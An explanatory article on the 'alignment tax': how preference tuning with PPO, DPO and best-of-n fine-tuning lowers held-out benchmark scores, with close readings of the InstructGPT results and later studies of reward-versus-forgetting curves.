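# Benchmark regressions during RLHF and the trade-off between reward and forgetting

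## Preference tuning and how its side effects are measured

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give answers that people prefer. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and nearly every chat assistant goes through some form of it. The model may get better at pleasing the people who judge it but worse at abilities that developers did not intend to change, such as translation, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Researchers call each such decline a regression, and they often call the overall loss the "alignment tax".

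### From next-word prediction to preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. A token is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text, so it may not do what a user wants. Given a question, it may well write five more questions, because many web pages do.

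In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described how they turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a three-step method that much later work copies. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, which they and OpenAI's customers had supplied, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Second, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, covering 33,000 prompts in all, and the team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Third, the team tuned the SFT model to earn high scores from the reward model, using 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put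 the procedure at under 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y), the reward. Its training loss for a pair of answers, where y₁ is the one the labeller preferred and y₂ the other, is

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of one point in reward therefore stands for a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the answer. The number is only a proxy for what people like. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others with an accuracy of about 70%.

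Most research on regressions covers three of the several methods for tuning a model on such preferences. In each, the reference model is the one that preference tuning starts from, usually the SFT model, and the tuned model is the result.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is the method behind InstructGPT. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights so that answers with a better score than expected become more probable and answers with a worse score less so. It keeps each step small. Left to itself this process drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

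r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty lowers the reward for any departure from the reference model's probabilities. With β at 0.1, for example, an answer that is ten times as probable as under the reference model loses 0.23 points of reward. The trade-off curves show how well this protects other abilities.

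**DPO** (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with the same loss as above, but replaces r(x, y) with β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). An answer's score is therefore higher the more the model has raised its probability relative to the reference model's. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. DPO takes little compute because it doesn't sample from the model during training.

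**Best-of-n fine-tuning**, or rejection sampling fine-tuning, uses a reward model but no reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. For each prompt in a batch, the current model writes n answers and the reward model scores them. The developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, exactly as in SFT, then repeat the cycle with the new model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used this method for its main experiments. Lin and colleagues sampled from the latest model in each round, rather than always from the starting one, because they found that far more sample-efficient.

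### Tests that the reward does not cover

A reward model learns from the prompts it sees. Among InstructGPT's, 46% asked for open-ended generation, 2.6% were "closed" questions with the source text supplied, and over 96% of the training data was in English. Reading comprehension and French translation hardly figure there. A held-out benchmark is a test of an ability like these, one that the reward does not measure, and the same handful recur throughout the research:

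| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer a question from a paragraph, or recognise that the paragraph holds no answer | F1 |
| DROP | Answer a question that takes counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph | F1 |
| WMT French–English | Translate French sentences into English | BLEU |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene | Accuracy |
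| ARC (Easy and Challenge) | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems of several steps | Accuracy of the final number |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Accuracy |

(ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has nothing to do with the ARC-AGI puzzles.)

In one DROP passage, the painting *Untitled* (1981) sells for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question is how many dollars above that estimate it sold for. The answer, 4.3 million, is not in the passage, so the model has to find both figures and subtract.

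F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model writes only "Denver", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A full sentence containing the right name also loses points, because the extra words lower precision. BLEU compares a translation with one or more human translations by counting the runs of up to four words that they share, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Neither score measures whether a reader would find the answer good.

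Results also depend on how the prompt presents the task. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before it, such as three French sentences with their translations. Base models gain a lot from the examples, which indicate what kind of text should come next. InstructGPT's preference figures give an idea of the size of the effect. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt only 71% of the time. Similarly, a tuned model may beat a zero-shot base model on a benchmark merely because it recognises the request, and that gain can hide a loss of skill.

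Averages across benchmarks can also hide a loss. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested its method zero-shot on two models, with the alignment strength at zero and at 2.0, and described the resulting drop in reasoning as slight. That description fits Llama 3.1 8B, where MMLU stayed at about 60 and GSM8K went from 57.0 to 54.7. It understates the loss for Qwen2.5 7B, where MMLU fell by two points but GSM8K fell from 82.2 to 65.5.

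### A fall from what?

A regression is measured against an earlier model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which one. The baseline is usually the base model or the SFT model, and the choice can affect the size of the measured loss and even whether there is one.

The measured regression depends on whether the tuned model is compared with the base model or the SFT model. If the base model scores 60 on a reading test, the SFT model 52 and the tuned model 50, the regression is ten points from the base model but only two from the SFT model, which makes preference tuning look nearly harmless. If SFT instead raises the score from 60 to 66 and preference tuning lowers it to 62, the tuned model has regressed four points from the SFT model but has not regressed from the base model.

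Papers differ in the baseline they use to measure regressions. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model. Lin and colleagues compared their model with the SFT model and described this as similar to the InstructGPT methodology, but only the benchmarks and the order of training were similar, not the baseline. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) also used the SFT model as its baseline. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a test of short factual questions, compared pretrained models with their finished versions, some of which had gone through SFT and some through RLHF. Most got worse, and two Baichuan2 models lost 47% and 28% of their F-score, but this comparison cannot show which stage of training caused the declines.

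There is some evidence that SFT alone can lower benchmark scores. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) reports that GPT-J's average few-shot scores fell after SFT, before any reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-J scores came from that model's original paper while the researchers measured the fine-tuned models themselves, and small differences in test set-up can change such scores. Still, a study of what preference tuning does should use the SFT model as its baseline. Comparing against the base model instead measures what a user gives up by choosing the assistant over the raw model.

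The baseline can also be unusually good at the tests in question. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text to the pretraining data to improve a model's later behaviour, and found that average benchmark scores were two to four points lower after the full training. The study suggests this may be because the makers of the original data mix had tuned it heavily on MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA (a test of physical common sense), so almost any change would lower the scores. That may be part of the explanation, but the MMLU score held steady.

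How an aligned model compares with its base model can depend on the test. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that aligned models did better than their base models on common benchmarks but worse on a range of tasks that reward unpredictability, such as games in which a player has to randomize moves. A higher MMLU score therefore does not rule out a loss on an untested task.

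### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the benchmarks, and at first it was about time. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, published *Aligning adds time*, now on the Alignment Forum. It proposed that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. The page does not use the word "tax". *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, a forum post from spring 2022, credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with making the term popular. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry on the alignment tax that lists a talk by Christiano under April 2020 and divides the possible responses into ways to pay the tax and ways to reduce it.

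In this broad sense the tax includes the extra developer time, extra compute and lost performance that come with making a system aligned. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry lists all three and warns that the word wrongly suggests money alone. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, narrowed the term to something they could measure, which was whether an aligned model does worse on ordinary tests. Their team at Anthropic put a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant in front of the test question, or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. On Python coding tests the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model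 size, though changes in formatting moved the score by much more. Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that RLHF causes forgetting, but the experiments did not use RLHF and so cannot show that. The phrase became attached to RLHF when OpenAI's researchers called InstructGPT's drops on several public datasets an example of an alignment tax.

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, later described three kinds of alignment tax in the post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which was circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, which Leike guessed for InstructGPT at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment causes, about nine months for GPT-3. Research on benchmark regressions concerns the performance tax.

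When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it said that developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about. Leike argued that customers who need the lost ability will move to a competitor with a similarly capable but less aligned model, and he thought that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive where switching is easy. His post also contains the main reason to doubt that benchmark losses lead to lost customers. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size because base models are hard to use, and standard benchmarks capture very little of that difference in usability.

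## The drops recorded for InstructGPT

An appendix to the InstructGPT paper lists every score from a comparison of models before and after preference tuning on a dozen or so public tests. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and three tuned versions of it, each at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). The models date from 2022 and are long out of date, but the scores still deserve a close reading because the paper's abstract describes the regressions as "minimal" and several are larger than that.

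### The models behind the scores

The SFT model is GPT-3 after 16 passes over the contractors' example answers. The PPO model was tuned against the reward model with a light KL penalty (β of about 0.02). The PPO-ptx model was tuned the same way, but with some ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's pretraining text mixed in to counter the regressions. Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" on its own to mean PPO-ptx. The plain PPO scores show the effect of preference tuning without the added pretraining text. OpenAI noted at the release that it had trained the models in its API on the same feedback data by a slightly different method, so none of these versions is quite what customers used.

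Ouyang and colleagues mostly chose models without looking at benchmarks. They picked the SFT model by its reward-model score and the PPO models by human ratings. However, when they set the strength of the pretraining mix, they looked for a value that would restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. PPO-ptx's recovery on those two tests is therefore partly due to this selection, and its results on translation and HellaSwag are cleaner evidence.

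The claim that the reward was unrelated to these tests also needs a small qualification. The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on several public datasets, including DROP. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to "historical reasons" and found similar results from other starting points.

### Scoring

For the tests that call for a written answer, the model always produced its most probable next token. The scorers cut the output at the first line break and compared what was left with a short target. In one DROP example, a passage gives a city's population by age group, the question is which group had the second most people, and the target is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly that gets an F1 of 1. "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is equally correct, but only three of its nine words are in the target, so its F1 is 0.5 if every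 word counts. A model that opens with a line of introduction and puts the answer on the next line gets no credit for the answer.

A chat assistant's habits can lower its scores a lot under these rules. Ouyang and colleagues observed that InstructGPT sometimes hedges on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility. SQuADv2 has a fixed phrase for questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, "Not in background", and a polite sentence with the same meaning shares few words with it.

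The prompts gave the models some help. Even the zero-shot prompts for the reading tests began with an instruction and ended with a cue for the answer. The few-shot prompts added four solved passages for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 solved examples for translation and HellaSwag, which showed the models the expected form of the answer.

On HellaSwag, the model doesn't write anything, so wordiness can't lower its score. The scorers computed the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each of the four continuations and picked the one with the highest average. (The paper has "lowest", presumably a slip.)

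### Few-shot scores of the largest models

These are the few-shot results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French–English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

Plain PPO lost about a quarter of GPT-3's score on SQuADv2, a fifth on DROP and a third on translation. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by only about three points, but the benchmark has over 10,000 questions, so the drop is too large to be chance. PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation.

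Plain PPO lowered scores most in the largest model. On SQuADv2, the few-shot loss relative to GPT-3 was 10.8 points at 1.3B parameters, 10.0 at 6B and 17.8 at 175B. Losses on DROP, translation and HellaSwag were also smallest at 6B and largest at 175B. As a result, the 175B PPO model did no better than the 6B one on SQuADv2 (51.95 against 52.34) and clearly worse on translation (26.58 against 29.96). Askell and colleagues had found the opposite with their prompted assistant, where larger models lost less on coding tests.

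These numbers don't establish that RLHF harms larger models more, because they don't separate the effect of size from those of training settings and chance. The same 6B reward model scored all three sizes, and Ouyang and colleagues were able to try only two learning rates at 175B, whereas they scanned a range for the smaller models.

### How much of the loss came with SFT

One way to divide the loss between SFT and reinforcement learning is to compare the SFT model's scores with those of GPT-3 and the PPO model. SFT accounts for 3.9 of the 17.8 points that PPO lost on SQuADv2 (22%) and 4.9 of the 13.4 points lost on translation (36%). On DROP, the SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so the whole loss came during reinforcement learning. On HellaSwag, the SFT model lost five points, more than the PPO model did. By this measure, reinforcement learning caused most of the loss on SQuADv2,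 DROP and translation, and none on HellaSwag.

PPO started from a separate set of SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues trained these with two passes over the example answers instead of 16, and mixed in 10% pretraining data, because they had found that this helped PPO. These models were also the reference for the KL penalty. The table does not include their benchmark scores, so we don't know how much of the drop came from SFT and how much from PPO.

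Two passes with some pretraining text should change GPT-3 less than 16 passes without any, so the real starting point was probably closer to GPT-3 than the SFT column is, and PPO's share of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation was probably larger than 78% and 64%. There is direct evidence only at the smallest size, 1.3B, where the SFT column is a poor stand-in for the model that PPO began with. In a longer run of PPO-ptx at that size, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's, while the SFT model in the table is below GPT-3 on both tests, by 12 points on few-shot SQuADv2.

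The same point applies to HellaSwag. The PPO model never went through those 16 passes, so it may have lost about three points from a start near GPT-3's level, rather than recovering two of the five points that SFT lost.

The published SFT model is a baseline for a different question, whether labellers prefer a model trained only on demonstrations or one also trained with reinforcement learning.

### With and without examples in the prompt

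Ouyang and colleagues write that plain PPO regresses on many datasets, "particularly in the few-shot setting". The results for the 175B models are more mixed. The next table gives the change from GPT-3 in points, with accuracies as percentages, and adds four tests. The tasks are to answer questions from a conversation about a passage (QuAC), identify which noun a pronoun refers to (Winograd), judge whether a passage supports a conclusion (RTE), and judge whether a snippet of text is positive or negative (SST).

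| Test | SFT, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | SFT, few-shot | PPO, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −20.6 | −3.9 | −17.8 |
| DROP | −11.7 | −14.5 | +0.6 | −7.5 |
| French–English | −2.0 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −13.4 |
| HellaSwag | −2.8 | −3.8 | −5.0 | −3.2 |
| QuAC | +2.7 | −8.0 | +3.4 | −9.4 |
| Winograd | −8.6 | −5.7 | −1.9 | −14.4 |
| RTE | +0.7 | +14.1 | +8.6 | +9.7 |
| SST | +0.9 | +2.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

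PPO's score drops more in the zero-shot setting than in the few-shot setting on all four tests that Ouyang and colleagues single out as regressions, and on DROP the zero-shot drop is nearly twice as large. The few-shot drop is larger on QuAC and on the Winograd test. The Winograd test has only 104 questions, so its 14-point drop amounts to 15 answers.

The remark fits the smaller models better. At 6B, PPO scored below GPT-3 on five of the eight tests zero-shot and on all eight few-shot. The 1.3B models' results on SST show how a zero-shot gain can hide a small loss. Zero-shot, GPT-3 labelled 59% of the snippets correctly and the PPO model 82%. With 15 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rose to 84% while the PPO model slipped to 79%.

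On DROP, by contrast, four solved examples raised the 175B GPT-3's score by about 8 points, the PPO model's by 15 and the SFT model's by 20, which brought the SFT model level with GPT-3. Because the SFT model recovered completely with these examples, it had presumably not lost the ability to do the task.

PPO-ptx's results also depend on the prompt. Few-shot, its worst shortfall among the eight tests is about three points, on translation. Zero-shot, it scored 15.23 on DROP, 45% below GPT-3's 27.53 and barely better than plain PPO's 13.08. At 6B it did worse on zero-shot DROP than plain PPO. Zero-shot is also how most people use an assistant. OpenAI announced that it did not "have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. That is roughly true of the few-shot scores but plainly untrue of zero-shot DROP. The paper's claim is more limited. It reports that PPO-ptx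 still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, though for SQuADv2 at 175B this holds only zero-shot, where PPO-ptx was 4.5 points behind.

### What rose

Scores for truthfulness rose the most, and nearly all of the gain came with reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Language models trained to judge whether an answer is true and whether it is informative scored the responses. They rated 25% of the 175B GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model, 75% for the PPO model and 69% for PPO-ptx.

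The size of that gain is doubtful. Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. Human evaluators found a "small but significant" improvement, except in the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3. The preprint still reports that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version.

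Some of the measured truthfulness also comes from declining to answer. One version of the prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. Given that instruction and a few sample questions, the 175B PPO model gave true answers 94% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 59% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe the PPO models as erring on the side of being truthful and uninformative, and they consider this an advantage over GPT-3, which was worse at withholding answers.

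RTE is the other clear gain. With examples in the prompt, the 175B models scored 61% for GPT-3, 70% for SFT, 71% for PPO and 77% for PPO-ptx. The test has only 277 yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets about half right and differences of a few points mean little. The smaller models show no steady trend, and the 6B PPO model lost ten points on the same few-shot test. It's safer to say that preference tuning did not hurt the largest model on RTE than that it improved the model's reasoning about passages.

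### The same models in front of labellers

The InstructGPT model that labellers preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time was PPO-ptx, which was trained with pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues found that this mixing made no large difference to labellers' preferences. PPO and PPO-ptx were therefore nearly indistinguishable in the comparison the developers cared about most, even though they were 18 points apart on few-shot SQuADv2.

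Labellers even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. On the benchmarks this is no contest, and GPT-3 wins easily:

| Test (few-shot) | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 58.33 | 69.75 |
| DROP | 23.89 | 35.27 |
| French–English | 27.67 | 39.93 |
| HellaSwag | 0.559 | 0.791 |

The team also tried the reverse, training for the benchmarks and then asking labellers to rate the results. They fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers rated both models about level with a well-prompted GPT-3 and below the SFT model. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to what customers ask for, since open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts,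 and classification and question answering only about 18%.

On customers' tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, labellers found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. SQuADv2 is a similar task, but InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on it zero-shot, with an F1 of 59.85 against 64.30. Both results can be right because the labellers checked for invented facts, while F1 measures word overlap with the reference answers.

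The 85% figure is weak evidence of how well the model serves customers with unusual needs, because the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. Someone who used GPT-3 mainly to translate from French would have noticed the drop in BLEU even if it barely changed an average over everyone's prompts.

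## How held-out scores move as reward rises

The InstructGPT tables give each test score only before and after preference tuning. Training runs for 500 batches in between, and a developer can stop after any of them. The score may fall steadily over those batches or dip and then rise again, so a developer needs the intermediate scores to decide whether to stop earlier. To get them, researchers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints), run the held-out tests on each copy and plot the results against some measure of how far tuning has gone. The choice of measure affects the shape of the plot.

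### What to put on the horizontal axis

The simplest measure of training progress is the number of steps, which always goes up and which the experimenter controls. But step counts are no use for comparing methods, because a PPO step on 512 sampled answers has little in common with a round of best-of-n fine-tuning on 2,048 selected ones. The pace varies even within one method. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained one model eight times with the same DPO-based recipe, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples. The runs reached the same stage between step 84 and step 98. Training loss is no better as a guide. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 variants of DPO on models with 1.5 billion parameters. In one variant the loss rose to 84, yet the resulting models averaged 52.6% on GSM8K, slightly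 above plain DPO's 49.8%.

Plotting held-out scores against reward shows directly how much they fall for each gain in the quantity the developer wants to raise. The plot doesn't show whether people would agree that the answers improved, and reward units are specific to one reward model. It also puts methods that don't use a reward model at a disadvantage. When Lin and colleagues plotted three methods against the same reward, best-of-n fine-tuning had a consistently better trade-off than DPO, but they called the comparison unfair because DPO doesn't optimise the reward directly. In their DPO training, the reward was slightly higher after half a pass over the data than after a full pass, although DPO's loss on validation pairs was lowest after the full pass.

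Reward can also fall during training. In Lin and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty with β below 0.05 let the model collapse before it reached its best reward. Typically, the model suddenly refused prompts or wrote unfinished sentences, and the reward dropped. When held-out scores from such a run are plotted against reward, the curve doubles back, so the same reward may belong to both a working model and a collapsed one.

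KL distance, the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It needs no reward model and works for any method, but its value depends on the text that the researcher measures it on. In Yuan's runs, the distance on the correct answers to one task was only 0.08 at the end of training, while accuracy on a different task had fallen by 30 points. KL distance also can't distinguish a change of tone from a change of fact.

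DPO also has a preference margin, which is the chosen answer's score, β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), minus the rejected answer's. The margin starts at zero, when the model is identical to the reference model, and grows as the model learns to separate the two answers. Nothing in the loss limits it. Some researchers consider that growth a danger in itself, and a variant called IPO uses a different loss that keeps the margin bounded. The margin can rise by the same amount whether the chosen answer has become more probable or the rejected one less probable, so it doesn't show which answer changed. It also gives no information about text outside the pairs.

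### A steady fall, and a rise before a fall

Lin and colleagues followed OpenLLaMA-3B through ten rounds of best-of-n fine-tuning. Their reference model was an SFT model they had trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The preference data came from Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, about 65,000 in total, to get 2,048 training examples.

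As reward rose over successive rounds, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Accuracy on the commonsense tests (ARC, PIQA and RACE, a set of school reading exams) rose at first and then fell. The best stopping point is therefore before the first round for translation and some way into training for commonsense questions.

This experiment covers one small model. The implementation notes from Lin and colleagues mention repeat runs with different seeds only for PPO, where they kept the best of three. The steady fall is still not much in doubt, because translation and reading comprehension scores fell together and InstructGPT's scores dropped on the same kinds of test. The rise and fall in commonsense accuracy is less certain, since it depends on where the curve turned in what may be a single run.

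The InstructGPT team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes instead of the usual 256,000, repeating the run with three random seeds. An episode is one sampled answer and its reward. There were only about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the model answered each one about 16 times instead of eight. The team used PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into the training to prevent regressions, but scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

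Describing the final scores as "slightly below GPT-3" understates the loss from preference tuning, because the run began above GPT-3. Much of the loss probably came within the normal length of training. The published 1.3B model, which stopped at 256,000 episodes, already scored a little below GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, at 58.33 against 58.86 on SQuADv2 and 23.89 against 25.43 on DROP. Training beyond 256,000 episodes lowered the benchmark scores, and the team found no benefit from it at this model size.

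### A DPO curve from eight runs

Yuan's study is small but has the most careful design of any here. It uses Qwen3.5-4B and covers US company filings. Yuan first trained the model on 862 example answers to get the reference model, then ran 180 steps of preference tuning on 549 pairs of answers. In 378 pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of about 200 words and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the chosen answer called a software tool and the rejected answer named the wrong tool.

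The objective modifies DPO by dividing each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so the margin is an average per token. It also adds a supervised loss on the chosen answers, the retention term, to stop their probability from falling. Yuan trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 0.034% of the total.

There were three tests of 160 questions each:

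- **Extraction:** find a company's ticker symbol, a section and a filing date in a passage and write them as a structured record.
- **JSON:** write a tool call in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
- **Routing:** classify a request by replying with exactly one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

The preference data contains no examples of extraction or routing. It does contain tool calls, so JSON is not strictly a held-out test.

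Yuan used an equivalence test to decide whether an ability had survived. An ordinary significance test checks for a change, so a small experiment can show "no significant difference" because it has too little data. An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is smaller than a stated bound. Yuan set the bound at ±5 points, or eight questions out of 160, and wrote down the criteria before running six of the eight seeds. To pass, a task needed 90% confidence intervals across seeds and across questions that were both entirely within ±5 points, and at least seven seeds had to fall within the bound individually.

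Extraction fell 0.55 points and passed. JSON fell 3.52 points and narrowly failed because the interval across questions reached −5.31, so the data can't rule out a loss slightly above five points. Across the eight runs, the JSON test had 45 new errors, 35 of them wrong company tickers, and no corrections. The reference model had made only two mistakes in 160, so there was almost no room for improvement. Routing fell 30.16 points, and the loss in individual runs ranged from 17 to 45 points.

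The checkpoints tell more than these end results. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight seeds:

| Mean margin | Extraction | JSON | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 97.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 |
| 0.75 (step 20) | 98.8 | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| 1.09 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 81.6 |
| 3.12 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 58.7 |
| 5.13 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 62.6 |
| 6.73 (step 180) | 97.0 | 95.2 | 63.6 |

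Routing lost 12 points before the margin reached about 1, lost another 23 between margins of 1 and 3, and then regained about five. Yuan warns that some of the early loss may come from the optimiser, because training began at the full learning rate without a warm-up. JSON fell by almost ten points but finished 3.5 points down. Most of the dip came from two seeds that fell to about 81% and 77% at a margin of 3 and later recovered. Extraction rose by two points, which is only three questions out of 160, and then drifted down.

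Routing accuracy partly recovered because the model gave fewer replies that were not on the list of labels. These made up about 20% of replies at a margin of 3, and many were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end of training they had fallen to 11%. Replies with a valid but wrong label rose throughout, from 15% at step 20 to 26% at the end. A developer who tracked only total accuracy would have missed this increase and concluded that the model was regaining its routing skill.

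### A collapse that came from the scorer

In the pilot runs, extraction accuracy also seemed to collapse. Under strict string matching at a margin of 3, it was far below the reference model's 97.5%, and it averaged 61.6% over all eight seeds of the full study. The model had changed how it wrote section names, for example "1" instead of "Item 1". When the scorer compared only the section numbers, accuracy was 98.8%.

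Yuan fixed this rule before the confirmatory runs. The change of style affected 37% of extraction answers at a margin of 3 but only 9% at the end of training, and at the peak it ranged from 3% to 77% across seeds. With a strict scorer, the extraction curve would therefore have dipped deeply and recovered strongly, much like the routing curve, even though the answers lost almost no information. The invented routing labels are different, because software that expects one of five labels can't use a sixth.

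### What a margin of 3 means

By the end of Yuan's training, the chosen answers were about as probable as they were under the reference model. More than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less probable. With β at 0.5, a margin of 7 per token means training had cut the probability of each token in a rejected answer by a factor of about a million on average.

The size of the margin also depends on the precision of the model's weights. Yuan trained on a version compressed to 4-bit weights, where the final margin was about 7. With the same trained additions on the uncompressed model, it was about 3. Compression affected the two kinds of pair differently, and even changed which kind had the larger average margin. Most of the routing damage came at margins of 1 to 3, but that range is specific to this set-up and isn't a threshold other teams can use.

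The results may not generalise for other reasons too. Yuan worked alone and tested one small model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preference pairs, and the chosen and rejected answers were easy to tell apart. Every run included the retention term, so it isn't known whether the rejected answers, the chosen answers or the supervised loss caused the damage. Extraction may have held up partly because at least 81 of its 160 questions concern a company and section that also supplied a preference pair. Yuan notes that a one-label reply is about as far as possible from the long prose that the pairs favoured. That would fit routing's large loss, but three tasks are too few to establish it. The pre-registration dates rest on Yuan's own records, which became public only in October 2026. Leaving out the two pilot seeds doesn't change the verdicts.

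### School maths after DPO

GSM8K is the benchmark that most often falls after training with DPO and related methods. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a variant of DPO that has no reference model and compared it with other methods on standard benchmarks. Its models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset mainly about general helpfulness. GSM8K was the most volatile benchmark, and almost every method lost accuracy on it in at least one setting. The exception was ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in a single step. MMLU scores hardly moved.

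ORPO also did well in Li's comparison of DPO variants, averaging 53.9% over five seeds against 49.8% for plain DPO. The gap is not statistically significant after correcting for the many variants Li tested, but ORPO's good results in both studies are still suggestive.

The largest losses come from *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), which trained models for maths. Plain DPO lowered the GSM8K score of a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters from 88.3% to 27.3%. Two of the other three starting models lost 7.0 and 16.2 points, and the last gained 0.9. GSM8K was close to the training target, so it was not a held-out test. The losses show that DPO can badly damage the skill it is meant to improve, which is a different problem from forgetting an unrelated one. The form of the preference data made a large difference. Step-DPO, which compares single reasoning steps instead of whole solutions, raised the scores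 of all four models by less than two points each.

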